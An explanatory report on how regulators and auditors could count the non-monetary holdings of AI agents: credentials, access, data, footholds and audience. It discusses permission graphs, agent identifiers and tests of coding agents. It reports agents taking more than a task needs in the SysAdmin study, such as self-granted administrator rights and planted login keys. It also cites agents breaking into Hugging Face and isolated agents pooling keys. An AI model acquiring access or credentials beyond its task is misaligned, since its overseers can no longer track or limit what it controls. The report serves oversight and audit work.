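# Measuring what AI agents accumulate besides money: access, credentials, information and influence

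## What an agent can gather besides money

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human help. For example, an agent might find a flight, pay for it and email the itinerary, while a chatbot would only answer questions about flights. Most current agents consist of a large language model, which is a program trained to produce text, and a layer of ordinary software that turns some of that text into commands. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this layer scaffolding and say it may include extra prompts, a memory, planning routines and access to outside tools.

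To book a trip, an agent needs things that somebody else owns or controls, such as a mailbox, a payment card or a list of passport numbers, and it may well still have them when the trip is over. Access and information are useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals has a reason to collect them, whatever its builders intended. A rule that limits what an agent may acquire therefore has to cover such things as well as money.

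Online services take instructions from other programs through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that the service will answer. The service must check where each request comes from. One way is an API key, which works like a password for programs. It is a long random string that the program sends with each request, and anybody who copies it can usually use it too. Another way is OAuth, a standard that many large services support. The account owner logs in, sees what a named program has requested, and agrees. The service then issues a token, a string that represents that consent. Each token has scopes, which specify what it allows, so a token with only a scope for reading mail does not let a program send any. Tokens often expire within hours, but the service may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new tokens over weeks or months.

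An agent can also accumulate memory and social accounts. A language model by itself retains nothing between sessions, so the scaffolding saves notes, documents and past conversations in files or a database and feeds the relevant parts back in later. A social account is an ordinary platform account for which the agent has a password or token, and it lets the agent reach the account's existing followers.

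### Five kinds of holding

A holding is anything other than money that an agent can use later. The table lists five kinds. Its last column describes an invented agent that handles bookings and publicity for a bicycle-hire shop.

| Kind | What it is | Everyday example | The invented shop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What the agent can do in a computer system | Being able to edit a family's shared calendar | Reads and sends the shop's mail; changes bookings |
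| Credential | A secret or signed token that a system accepts as proof of permission | The password to a streaming service | Three: a mailbox token, a booking-system API key, a social-account password |
| Information | Stored data that the agent can retrieve | A saved list of addresses for holiday cards | 6,000 customer records |
| Foothold | Something the agent has placed in a system that keeps working after its task or its original credential has ended | A mail-forwarding rule that nobody removed after a holiday | One reminder script, still running after a spring promotion |
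| Audience | The people who receive the agent's messages | The readers of a club newsletter | 4,000 newsletter subscribers |

Access and credentials need to be counted separately because the amount of one is a poor guide to the amount of the other. A permission is a rule in a computer system that lets a named party do a certain thing to a certain resource. An expired token is a credential that grants no permissions, while one administrator password may open every file a company has.

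Suppose the invented agent has a spending limit of $500 a month. In one week it spends $40 on advertising, creates a second API key on the booking system's settings page, copies another 2,000 customer records into its memory and gains 300 subscribers. The ledger shows only the $40. The key and the copies cost nothing, so no dollar limit, however low, would have stopped the agent from getting them, and the subscribers remain after the advertising money is spent. The ledger also leaves out other people's money that the agent can move. An agent that can make transfers from the shop's bank account may have a balance of zero in its own name. Each holding could be given a dollar price, but pricing them brings its own difficulties.

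*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes regulating agency itself rather than what an agent accumulates. It defines agency as how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Boddy and Joseph would measure these from the model's internal activations and set legal limits on the result. They acknowledge that the method still needs empirical validation. Even if it worked, two copies of one model could get the same score while one had no credentials and the other administered a hospital's network. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to count what each one holds.

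### Distinctions that every count depends on

A stock is what an agent holds at one moment, and a flow is what it gains or loses over a period. The invented agent begins its week with three credentials. During the week it creates the second booking key, the shop's owner gives it a token for the accounting software, and the owner deletes the original booking key. It ends the week with a stock of four, after a flow of two in and one out. A limit on how many credentials an agent may have applies to the stock of four, and a limit on new credentials per week applies to the inflow of two. An agent that replaces its only token every hour has a stock of one but an inflow of 168 a week. Readers can't check a reported "number of credentials" against either limit unless they know whether it is a stock or an inflow.

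Holding something is also different from using it. An agent holds the accounting token from the moment the owner hands it over, even if the agent never opens the accounts. Activity logs record use, so an auditor who reconstructs holdings from them alone will miss every unused token. An agent can also use something without holding it afterwards, as when it reads a file once and keeps nothing.

The owner granted the accounting token, but the agent acquired the second booking key by itself. When the owner deleted the original key, she may have thought she had cut off access to the booking system, but the agent still had the second key. Self-acquired holdings deserve their own column because no person has a list of them. It is not always clear whether a holding was granted or self-acquired. If the owner had written "sort out the booking system", reasonable people could disagree about whether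 that covered a new key.

A proxy is something people count because they cannot observe the quantity they care about. Influence, for example, is the difference an agent makes to what people believe or decide, compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that difference directly, so people tend to count subscribers instead, which is easy. Reach, the number of distinct people who receive an agent's messages in a stated period, is a somewhat better proxy because it leaves out dead addresses and counts a person with two subscriptions once. But reach is still a proxy, and once a limit applies to a proxy, the party under the limit can change the proxy without changing the quantity it stands for, for instance by having another account repost every message.

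### What EU law already counts

The *EU AI Act*, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, already uses a few non-money quantities to help decide which general-purpose AI models count as models "with systemic risk". General-purpose models are the broadly capable models on which most agents run. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII.

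Annex XIII has seven criteria. Most describe the model and its training, such as the number of parameters and the amount of computation. Three of the quantities in it resemble holdings:

- the number of registered end-users;
- the number of registered business users established in the Union, where 10,000 or more create a presumption that the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market;
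- the tools the model has access to, which appear alongside its level of autonomy in the criterion on capabilities.

The 10,000 figure creates a presumption about one criterion but does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class. Under Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission should base its decision on an overall assessment of the criteria. Article 52(4), in the copy on the compliance site myctrl.tools, says only that the Commission "may designate" a model. The provider of a designated model takes on further duties, including risk management. According to the European Commission's published answers on the Act, this has to consider the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. Annex XIII sets no cap on users or tools, so a provider can add more of both without breaking any rule in it, however many it already has.

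The annex also fits agents poorly because it assesses models, not individual agents. The European Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that agents are not a separate category under the Act, but adds that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates the underlying model. One model may run inside thousands of agents, each with different credentials and files. Annex XIII would cover the model's user count and tools, but not the agents' tokens, stored records and footholds. The number of registered users is also a proxy for reach, and it is contestable enough that the Commission's research service published an external study of that criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

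The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, revised the Act but did not change the criteria in Annex XIII or Articles 51 to 55. It amended Annexes I and VIII and added Annex XIV, which mentions "Agentic AI" in a code that defines which systems an assessment body is qualified to check, but attaches no quantity to it. The Commission can still update the Annex XIII criteria, including the figure of 10,000, without a new Act. It would do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that enters into force unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

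### How often agents take more than a task needs

Whether a limit on holdings is worthwhile depends partly on whether agents gather things without being asked. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested this in *SysAdmin* by having seven language models act as system administrators on a simulated server. The paper defines power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task requires.

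One test for power-seeking uses tasks for which an honest solution is enough but taking something extra would look advantageous. In one task, the model has to create a user account that can only read log files. A power-seeking model would also edit the system's settings to give itself full administrator rights without a password. In another, the model has to set up secure remote login, and the warning sign is that it adds its own login key to the administrator's account. The administrator rights would be a form of access, while the login key would be a credential that could let the model back in after the task was over.

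Each run consisted of ten tasks in a fixed order, with up to 25 turns per task. Every model completed ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. None of the conditions told the model to gather anything. The first used a plain prompt, and the others added a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, or both.

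Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks (1.82 percent). Human reviewers examined all 51 and rejected 11 of the flags, leaving 40 tasks (1.43 percent). The corrected rates by model range from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models between 0.28 and 1.54 percent. The threat of termination alone did not raise the rate. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with the threat and 14 of 700 with the plain prompt, but these counts are too small to support a conclusion about the difference.

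Nearly half the flags came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was flagged on 24 tasks (a raw rate of 6 percent). Azarm and colleagues attribute some of these flags to hallucination. The model would finish a task, see the name of another in the queue, guess what it involved and start on it. In one run it installed two programs and began writing a script for a project it had made up. Hallucination makes the result harder to interpret in a study of motives, but it may not matter much to an auditor, because the programs are on the server either way.

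A rate of power-seeking does not exactly measure how often agents acquire things. Some flagged behavior involves no new holding. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went back to repair earlier failed tasks to stay above the 70 percent line. The researchers also tuned their judges not to flag unneeded use of administrator rights where that was standard practice, though a count of holdings would include that surplus access. These models may therefore have taken more than they needed more often than the 1.82 percent rate indicates.

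It is also uncertain how many cases the judge missed. The reviewers first checked 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had passed as benign and found no errors. They checked some more with the same result, then assumed that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were benign. Finding no misses in a sample of 51 is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a miss rate of almost 6 percent, about three times the headline figure. The further checks lower that upper limit, but the study does not report how many there were. In a separate test, the prompt openly told the model to acquire privileges, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge catches blatant cases, but it is weaker evidence that the judge catches subtle ones.

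Deployed agents differ from this set-up in ways that probably matter. The models worked on one kind of job, on a sealed machine, for at most 250 turns, and newer models have replaced all seven. The flagged rate was 8.7 percent on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, against 1.0 percent on those finished within five, although the overall correlation was weak and Gemini's hallucinations may explain part of it. If the pattern is real, agents that work for days would be flagged more often than these models were on average. Azarm and colleagues leave open how well their results transfer to long deployments with high autonomy. A much less reassuring case came the same month, when agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

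## Deciding whose holdings are counted, and from what date

A larger invented example than the bicycle shop's is an agent that handles customer support and marketing for an online retailer. An auditor counts its holdings on 1 March and again on 31 March. The agent runs as a coordinator with two sub-agents, one for support and one for marketing, and all three read and write the same folder of files and keys. The retailer also runs an agent that forecasts warehouse stock and keeps its data elsewhere. Depending on how the auditor defines a single agent, the retailer has one, two, three or four agents, and the totals per agent differ in each case.

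### The choice of unit

The smallest possible unit is one running instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance as roughly one chat session, meaning the text the model is working from plus the user who started it. Under this definition, even regenerating an answer creates a new instance, so an agent that works for a month could go through thousands. Small units help investigators trace an incident, which is what Chan and colleagues had in mind. But their main definition leaves out memory, where much of what an agent gathers ends up.

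A limit per instance, or per agent, is also easy to defeat. Suppose the law allows ten credentials per agent, and a deployer (the party that runs the agent) wants an agent with sixty. It can start ten agents with six credentials each. All ten comply, and if they can open the same folder of keys, each can use all sixty. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that starting another instance is far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company. Such a split need not be deliberate evasion. The paper cites Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents by itself.

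Counting larger units closes some of these gaps. If the auditor counts all instances of one deployment (one set-up of model, instructions and tools) as one holder, running extra copies no longer splits the holdings, but the deployer can still split them by creating ten slightly different deployments. If the auditor counts an agent together with its sub-agents, the retailer's coordinator and its two helpers become one holder, but ten agents that the deployer started separately would still count as ten.

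Counting everything that one deployer runs would stop all of this, but it penalises large honest firms. Suppose the limit is 100 credentials per deployer. A bank with 400 agents, each with two credentials and separate storage, has 800 and breaks the rule, while a fraudster whose only agent has 90 complies. The bank could get under the limit without making anyone safer by moving its agents into subsidiaries.

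### Tests from accounting, ownership and takeover law

Accounting has also had to decide when separate holders count as one. IFRS 10, the international standard on consolidated accounts, determines when a parent company must add another entity's assets to its own. According to the guide *Consolidated Financial Statements (IFRS 10)*, the parent must have power over the entity, exposure or rights to variable returns from it, and the ability to use that power to affect those returns. The part about returns doesn't fit software very well. Without it, the test groups a coordinator with the sub-agents it directs, but it misses agents that share a folder as equals, because none of them directs the others. The retailer does control all of them, but grouping them on that basis is counting by deployer again.

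The standard also requires the parent to reassess control whenever the facts change, and this requirement is worth keeping. If the warehouse agent gets access to the shared folder on 12 March, it should be counted as part of the unit from that day, not from the next audit.

Beneficial-ownership rules identify the people behind a company. The US Corporate Transparency Act covers anyone who owns or controls at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. A percentage makes sense for shares because two people can't each own the whole of the same share, but ten agents that can all read one key each have the whole key. A fixed threshold is also easy to stay under. Without its control test, the Act would miss five owners with 20 percent each. These rules are better suited to finding a responsible person than to grouping agents, and the American ones have become less useful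 even for that. Arbel and colleagues note that US-created companies are now exempt from reporting.

Takeover law comes closest to what an auditor of agents needs. Under the UK Takeover Code, an investor who reaches 30 percent of a company's voting rights must normally offer to buy out the other shareholders. Two investors could try to avoid this by buying 20 percent each, so the Code adds together the holdings of people "acting in concert". These are people who cooperate, under a formal or informal understanding, to gain or consolidate control of the company, even if neither controls the other. The Code presumes that some related parties, such as a parent company and its subsidiary, are acting in concert unless they show otherwise.

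A shared store could create the same kind of presumption for agents. Two agents would count as one unit if either can use files or keys that the other puts in the store, unless the deployer shows that neither can do so in practice. An agent would also count as one unit with any agent it directs, as in consolidated accounts. The retailer's coordinator and sub-agents would then be one holder, and the warehouse agent another.

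Arbel and colleagues would group agents differently. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out AI agents with stable and coherent goals. They argue for thick identity using identical twins, Anna and Betty. The law must treat the twins as two if Betty doesn't care about Anna, because punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. It must treat them as one if each is content as long as either gets what she wants. That seems right for punishment, but it is much less practical for counting holdings, because an auditor can't observe goals, and Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different ones. The auditor can check who can open a folder, and a stolen customer list in that folder is available to every agent with access, whatever its goals.

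The presumption should not cover agents that only read the same product catalogue or public website, because they gain nothing from each other. If a firm lets all its agents write to one company-wide drive, they would count as a single large unit. The firm could change that by giving them separate drives, which would also reduce what each agent can use. A per-deployer limit would count the agents together either way. Deployers should probably still report a total for everything they run, with no limit on that total, so that a regulator can notice sixty credentials spread over ten agents. A store that the auditor doesn't know about is a harder problem. About 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents pooled files and keys in July 2026, and an auditor reviewing their intended access settings would have put them in separate units.

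### What agent identifiers can settle

An identifier is a unique string that refers to one thing, as a tail number refers to one aircraft. Chan and colleagues propose IDs that combine an instance's identifier with other information about it, which could include the instances that created it and those it has created. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly gives every sub-agent its own ID and a verifiable link to its parent. An auditor who finds the retailer's marketing sub-agent can follow such links to the coordinator, and from there to the support sub-agent.

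The technical standards now in preparation leave more open. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) is a draft on naming running software from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Each name contains a trust domain, meaning a set of systems under common security rules. An issuer authorised by that domain assigns the names and chooses what each one covers, which may be a single instance, a deployment or a whole service. Many instances may share one name.

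*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to agents and requires exactly one such identifier for each. This doesn't settle the count, because the retailer could give its coordinator and sub-agents one shared identifier or three separate ones, and both choices appear to fit the drafts. A company that issues identifiers for its own systems can therefore decide how many agents it seems to have, even though it is the party under the limit. A regulator would have to specify what one identifier covers before using identifiers as a unit. The details may also change, since the IETF working group has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with a successor.

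Matching an agent's identifiers across companies is also difficult. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet, from local ones, which have meaning only within one provider's domain. If the retailer's agent has one local identifier at its mail provider and another at its advertising platform, no one can tell from the identifiers alone that they belong to the same agent.

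Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a registry that could help determine whose holdings to count. Each agent would register under a responsible legal person and receive a pseudonymous identifier, which other parties could trace through the registry when necessary. The registry is meant to track agents that people fork, clone or merge, and to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as those that exist for 20 years. However, people dealing with an agent would not have to check its identity. An identifier can also mislead because someone may steal it, a risk raised in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025).

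Arbel and colleagues go further and propose a new legal entity for this purpose, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could own property and make contracts, and every act in its name would need a digital certificate. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill along these lines. An A-corp would make it clear to an auditor who owns a bank account or contract. It would help less with the holdings this report covers, since an agent needs no certificate to copy a customer file or leave a script running on a server.

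### When an agent works under a person's account

If the retailer's support manager gives the agent her mailbox password, the mail service records everything the agent does under her name. Chan and colleagues point out that user accounts separate the activities of AI systems only when those systems work for different users. Two agents using her mailbox would therefore look the same.

OAuth tokens can avoid this. In Kasselman and colleagues' scheme, a token has one field for the agent, `client_id`, and another, `sub`, for the person or system on whose behalf it acts. Under the draft, audit records should also include both. An auditor who searches by `sub` alone would put the agent's access under the manager's name, so a count of the agent's holdings should start from `client_id`. This method doesn't work for passwords or ordinary API keys, which, as Kasselman and colleagues point out, do not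 convey identity.

Whatever the agent can do through the manager's account should count as the agent's holding from the day it could first sign in, even though the manager owns the account. A token gives the agent whatever its scopes allow, while her password gives it everything the account can do. The holding lasts until someone revokes the token, or changes the password and closes any open sessions, even if the task ends sooner. If two agents in the same unit use the account, the auditor counts it once.

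Official guidance on this is still at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public how to handle agents that act "on behalf of" someone, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST. Their planned project will initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources, although a regulator may need the most help with those.

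### Opening balances, grants and helpers

An opening balance is the stock at the start of the first period. It should include everything the agent can use on that date, no matter when the agent acquired it. A deployer who wants to enter zero should have to show that the agent starts with nothing. If nobody can establish a figure, the entry should be "unknown".

The balance also has to carry over when the agent changes. Booth and colleagues ask whether agent identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task. If the identity lasts for one task and the balance is tied to it, every new task starts from zero, even when the folder of keys is still there. The same could happen when a deployer installs a newer model. The simplest remedy is to attach the balance to the holdings, so that whichever agent can use them next starts with the previous agent's final balance.

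The auditor records granted and self-acquired holdings in separate columns but counts both towards the stock, since a granted key opens the same systems as one the agent made. In unclear cases, the auditor can require a dated record of a named person giving the agent that specific holding before classifying it as granted. The bicycle-shop owner's instruction to "sort out the booking system" would not be enough, so a key the agent created under it counts as self-acquired. If the owner approves the key afterwards, the auditor notes the approval but does not reclassify the key. Otherwise a deployer could approve everything just before an audit and report that its agent had acquired nothing on its own.

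The agent may also rely on someone else's access. Suppose a freelancer has the password to the retailer's advertising account and makes whatever changes the agent emails to him. The agent can then change the advertisements without having a credential for the account. IFRS 10 deals with a similar problem under a heading on relationships with other parties, which also appears in the Australian edition, AASB (2011). A company has to take account of "de facto agents", parties it can direct to act on its behalf, even without a contract. By analogy, the auditor should list the freelancer's access in a third column if he routinely carries out the agent's requests without deciding for himself. The auditor would not count the access of an advertising agency that reviews each request and sometimes refuses. For cases in between, the best evidence is probably a sample of past requests and replies.

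### The retailer's agent in March

Under these rules, the coordinator and its two sub-agents are one unit, and the auditor arrives at the following invented figures.

| Holding | 1 March | 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 5 | 9, one of the new ones with an issuing right |
| Customer data | One file on 20,000 people | Three copies of a file on 60,000 people, of whom 2,000 have health details |
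| Footholds | 0 | 2 |
| Followers | 8,000 | 50,000 |

An issuing right is the ability to create new credentials, for example with a signing key or an administrator account. The retailer has dated records for two of the four new credentials. The other two, including the one with the issuing right, have no dated records, so they go in the self-acquired column.

The social account already had the 8,000 followers when the agent started, because the retailer had run it for years. They still belong in the opening balance, since the agent could reach them from its first day. Leaving them out would make the agent's net gain in March look like 50,000 followers instead of 42,000.

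The table has no row for access, which needs its own count. The table would also miss anything the agent gained after 1 March and gave up before 31 March. A deployer that knows both dates could move keys out of the shared folder on 30 March and put them back on 1 April. The auditor should therefore do another count on at least one date that the deployer doesn't know in advance.

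## Counting access: from listed permissions to what the agent can bring about

The auditor still needs to add a row for access to the table for the retailer's agent. A count of the permissions listed in the settings of every system the agent uses is a poor guide to what the agent can do, even though it is the obvious measure and easy to get.

### Listed permissions

The number of permissions an agent has depends on the unit counted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where programmers keep code in repositories. The assistant has an older kind of access token with the scope `repo`, which gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open. Suppose this is the token's only scope and the user can open 50 repositories. An auditor would get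 1 by counting scopes, about 40 by counting tools, and up to 2,000 by counting each tool on each repository. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools on that repository.

Parkinson and colleagues define a permission as one operation on one resource, the definition that gives 2,000. Its advantage is that the total falls when the user restricts the token to one repository. But it counts reading a public page the same as deleting a database. To reflect such differences, they suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, similarly weights 15 permissions at 1, 2 or 3 by risk, so an agent with all of them scores 31. Weights help but can still mislead. On the 1-3-9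 scale, an agent that can read ten product pages scores higher (10) than one that can decide who has access to the payroll (9).

A regulator may care more about an agent's surplus permissions, the ones it has but doesn't need, than about the total. Parkinson and colleagues cite several striking figures on surplus permissions, but their sources measure quite different things.

The most quoted figure is that cloud accounts use only 1 percent of their permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a Microsoft post (2023) about the company's report on cloud permissions, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of Cloud Permissions Are Actively Used* attributes the same figure to that report. The report covers the accounts of both people and programs. Microsoft also found that more than 80 percent of the programs' accounts were inactive. Inactive accounts use none of their permissions, so they probably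 explain part of the gap between permissions granted and permissions used.

Microsoft's other reports use different measures. The *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90 percent of accounts used less than 5 percent of their permissions, in a sample of over 150 organisations. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* covers 209 million accounts and puts use at 2 percent of 51,000 granted permissions. Since 51,000 is far less than one permission per account, it is presumably the number of different kinds of permission, about 1,000 of which were used at all. The two figures don't form a trend, because only the 2021 figure describes what most individual accounts leave unused. Microsoft was also selling software that manages permissions, and its samples may not be typical because they came from customers and from organisations that had undergone a risk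 assessment.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 447,238 workflows in 213,854 GitHub repositories. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test each change to a program. The paper found that 99.8 percent of the workflows had too much access, and that nearly all could write to the repository as well as read it. This figure is the share of workflows with any surplus access, not the share of permissions that are surplus. If every workflow had 100 permissions and needed 99, then 100 percent of workflows would have too much access, but only 1 percent of permissions would be surplus.

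Parkinson and colleagues' only figure on surplus power in AI agents comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang and colleagues, 2026). Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of cases. The figure measures which tools the agents used, not which ones they had access to.

An unused permission is not always surplus. The retailer may need the right to restore a backup only once in five years. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that what an agent needs also depends on how it does the job. In their example, an agent can write a report by processing approved records locally, or by retrieving a broader dataset and sending it to an outside analysis service. If it chooses the outside service, it needs every extra permission. The auditor should therefore measure surplus against the plan that does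 the job well enough with the least access, which takes judgement.

The count also depends on which list of permissions the auditor reads. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. If nothing else checks the recipient, the agent has permission to write to anyone, and the auditor should count that permission rather than the narrower one in the policy.

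### Resources the agent can reach through other programs

Suppose the retailer's agent can read the product catalogue, send the newsletter and write the instructions for a nightly job. The job has 20 other permissions, including changing prices and issuing refunds. The agent's own list has only 3 permissions, but it can also use the job's 20 because it decides what the job does. Its effective access, meaning everything it can bring about directly or through other accounts and programs, is therefore 3 + 20 = 23 permissions.

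For a bigger system, the auditor can draw a graph. Each agent, job or account is a point with its own set of permissions, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first can direct the second. The auditor follows the arrows from the agent and collects the permissions at every point she reaches. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls the result "effective autonomy". In symbols, it is

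E(U) = the union of A(V) over every V that U can reach, including U itself,

where A(V) is the set of actions assigned to V. A union counts each action once. If two of the job's 20 permissions were ones that the agent already had, the total would be 21. If the job could in turn direct an accounting program with 15 further permissions, the original 23 would become 38.

The 23 could be too high. If the agent can only start the job, and the job always makes the same backup, the agent has gained only the ability to make that backup. Parisel deliberately counts the worst case by including all the actions of every agent in reach, and he says that an influence path does not prove command over those agents. An auditor could report 23 as an upper figure, along with a lower one that covers only what she has confirmed by testing.

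Parisel also leaves some connections out of the graph. Two agents are connected if one can write something that the other reads, or if they can exchange messages, but he draws an arrow only if the pair's score reaches a threshold that the organisation chooses. The score is higher when the agents' resources are far apart in the organisation or more sensitive. His worked example has ten agents and five one-way connections, four of which reach the threshold. Three of those four are exactly on it, so a slightly higher threshold would leave a single arrow. This may be reasonable when a company is setting its own priorities, but a party under a limit should not be able to choose the threshold. For an audit, it is safer to include every connection.

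### Whether a right can spread

The graph shows access on one day. By the next day, the agent may have given a permission to another account or used its right to issue credentials to create a new one. A cautious legislator might therefore want proof that an agent could never obtain certain permissions, such as the right to move money.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that resource. Fixed rules determine how the table can change. One rule might let the owner of a file give somebody else the right to read it, and another might add a new user. A right leaks if some sequence of these changes can add it to a cell that didn't have it before.

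They proved that no procedure can decide for every system of this kind whether a given right can leak. Their proof uses rules that make the table imitate an arbitrary computer program, so that the right leaks exactly when the program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will finish.

A law should therefore not assume that one test can determine, for every possible permission system, whether an agent could gain a given right. But the theorem does not make any particular system impossible to analyse. The retailer's lawyer would be misusing it if he cited it as proof that nobody could tell whether the retailer's agent might gain the right to move money. The theorem also applies only when the rules can keep adding users or resources. If both are fixed, there is always a procedure that answers the question, although it may take impractically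 long.

The take-grant model, from the same period, allows only a few kinds of change, which makes the question quick to answer. It is a graph whose arrows carry rights, including two special ones called "take" and "grant". If the agent has the "take" right over the nightly job, it can acquire any right the job has. If it has the "grant" right over the job, it can pass its own rights to the job. Parties can also create new points and give up rights. In *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (1977), Lipton and Snyder showed how to decide whether a right can spread from one party to another in time proportional to the size of the graph.

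A regulator could require high-risk agents to run on a permission system whose rules make the question decidable. The deployer would submit the graph, the rules and the answer, and an independent auditor could repeat the calculation. The answer would be cautious, because the model assumes that everyone who can pass on a right will do so. But commercial cloud services have expiry times and other conditions that the basic model omits, so the auditor would also have to check how the service's permissions were translated into the model. A simpler rule would probably be enough for most deployers: only a person may change permissions, and someone must recount them after each change.

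### Outcomes and who must take part in them

Neither a permission list nor a graph shows whether the agent needs somebody's approval. To measure this, *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from a portfolio, a fixed list of outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder. Each entry specifies a result, whichever tool the agent uses. Replacing a credential, for example, counts only if the new one works and the old one has stopped working.

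They then find the groups of participants, or "principals", that can achieve each outcome. A principal can be a person or an AI model. A group is a minimal sufficient coalition if it can achieve the outcome but could not if any member were removed. In their example, a bank wants to pay compensation to a client. If the case handler can pay directly, she is a minimal sufficient coalition by herself. If a reviewer has to approve the payment, the two of them form one. If neither has access to payments, no coalition can achieve the outcome. A colleague who only watches is never part of a minimal coalition, because the payment would go through without him.

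Chen and colleagues calculate three measures from the coalitions. Let N be the number of declared outcomes and P the number that are possible.

- System Authority is the share of declared outcomes that are possible: P / N.
- Authority Separation is the average number of principals needed for a possible outcome: the sum of m(x) over the possible outcomes, divided by P. Here m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x.
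- Principal Authority is the authority of one participant p: the sum of 1/d(p, x) over all declared outcomes, divided by N. Here d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes p. An outcome adds 1 if p can achieve it alone, 1/2 if p needs one other principal, and 0 if p has no necessary part in it.

A system can change while it runs, for instance when an agent starts a sub-agent. Chen and colleagues consider every state the settings allow and use the smallest coalition found in any of them. A power the agent has only at certain moments therefore counts in full.

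### Measurements of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenCode, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Their portfolio, Agent-599, has 599 outcomes in 46 categories, ranging from reading private files to deploying software and changing business records. They studied the source code of specific versions of each agent and ran tests in controlled environments with synthetic data. The table combines configurations with identical results. "Review" means a second AI model checks the agent's actions.

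| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Possible for one principal alone | System Authority | Authority Separation | Main assistant's own authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask, Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 0.997 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build, OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 0.922 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
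| Gemini Default + Review | 552 | 11 | 0.922 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 0.922 | 1.692 | 0.603 |
| Gemini Auto-edit + Review | 552 | 11 | 0.922 | 2.672 | 0.364 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 0.922 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo + Review | 552 | 11 | 0.922 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 0.127 | 1.092 | 0.121 |
| Gemini Plan + Review | 76 | 11 | 0.127 | 1.947 | 0.071 |

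In Codex's Ask mode a person approves certain actions, and in Auto mode an AI reviewer called Guardian does. Full Access added only two outcomes to the 597 already possible, so an auditor who counted only possible outcomes would have seen almost no change. But it also removed the reviewer from 279 others, which raised the share that the assistant could achieve alone from 53 percent to 100 percent.

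The two Plan modes show why the name of a setting is weak evidence of what an agent can do. OpenCode's Plan restricts its main agent from ordinary file editing, so a list of permissions would probably be shorter than in Build mode, but the measured outcomes were identical in both modes. Gemini's Plan removes the tool for running general commands, which reduced the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76. Since that one tool accounted for 476 outcomes, the result is strong evidence against measuring access by counting tools.

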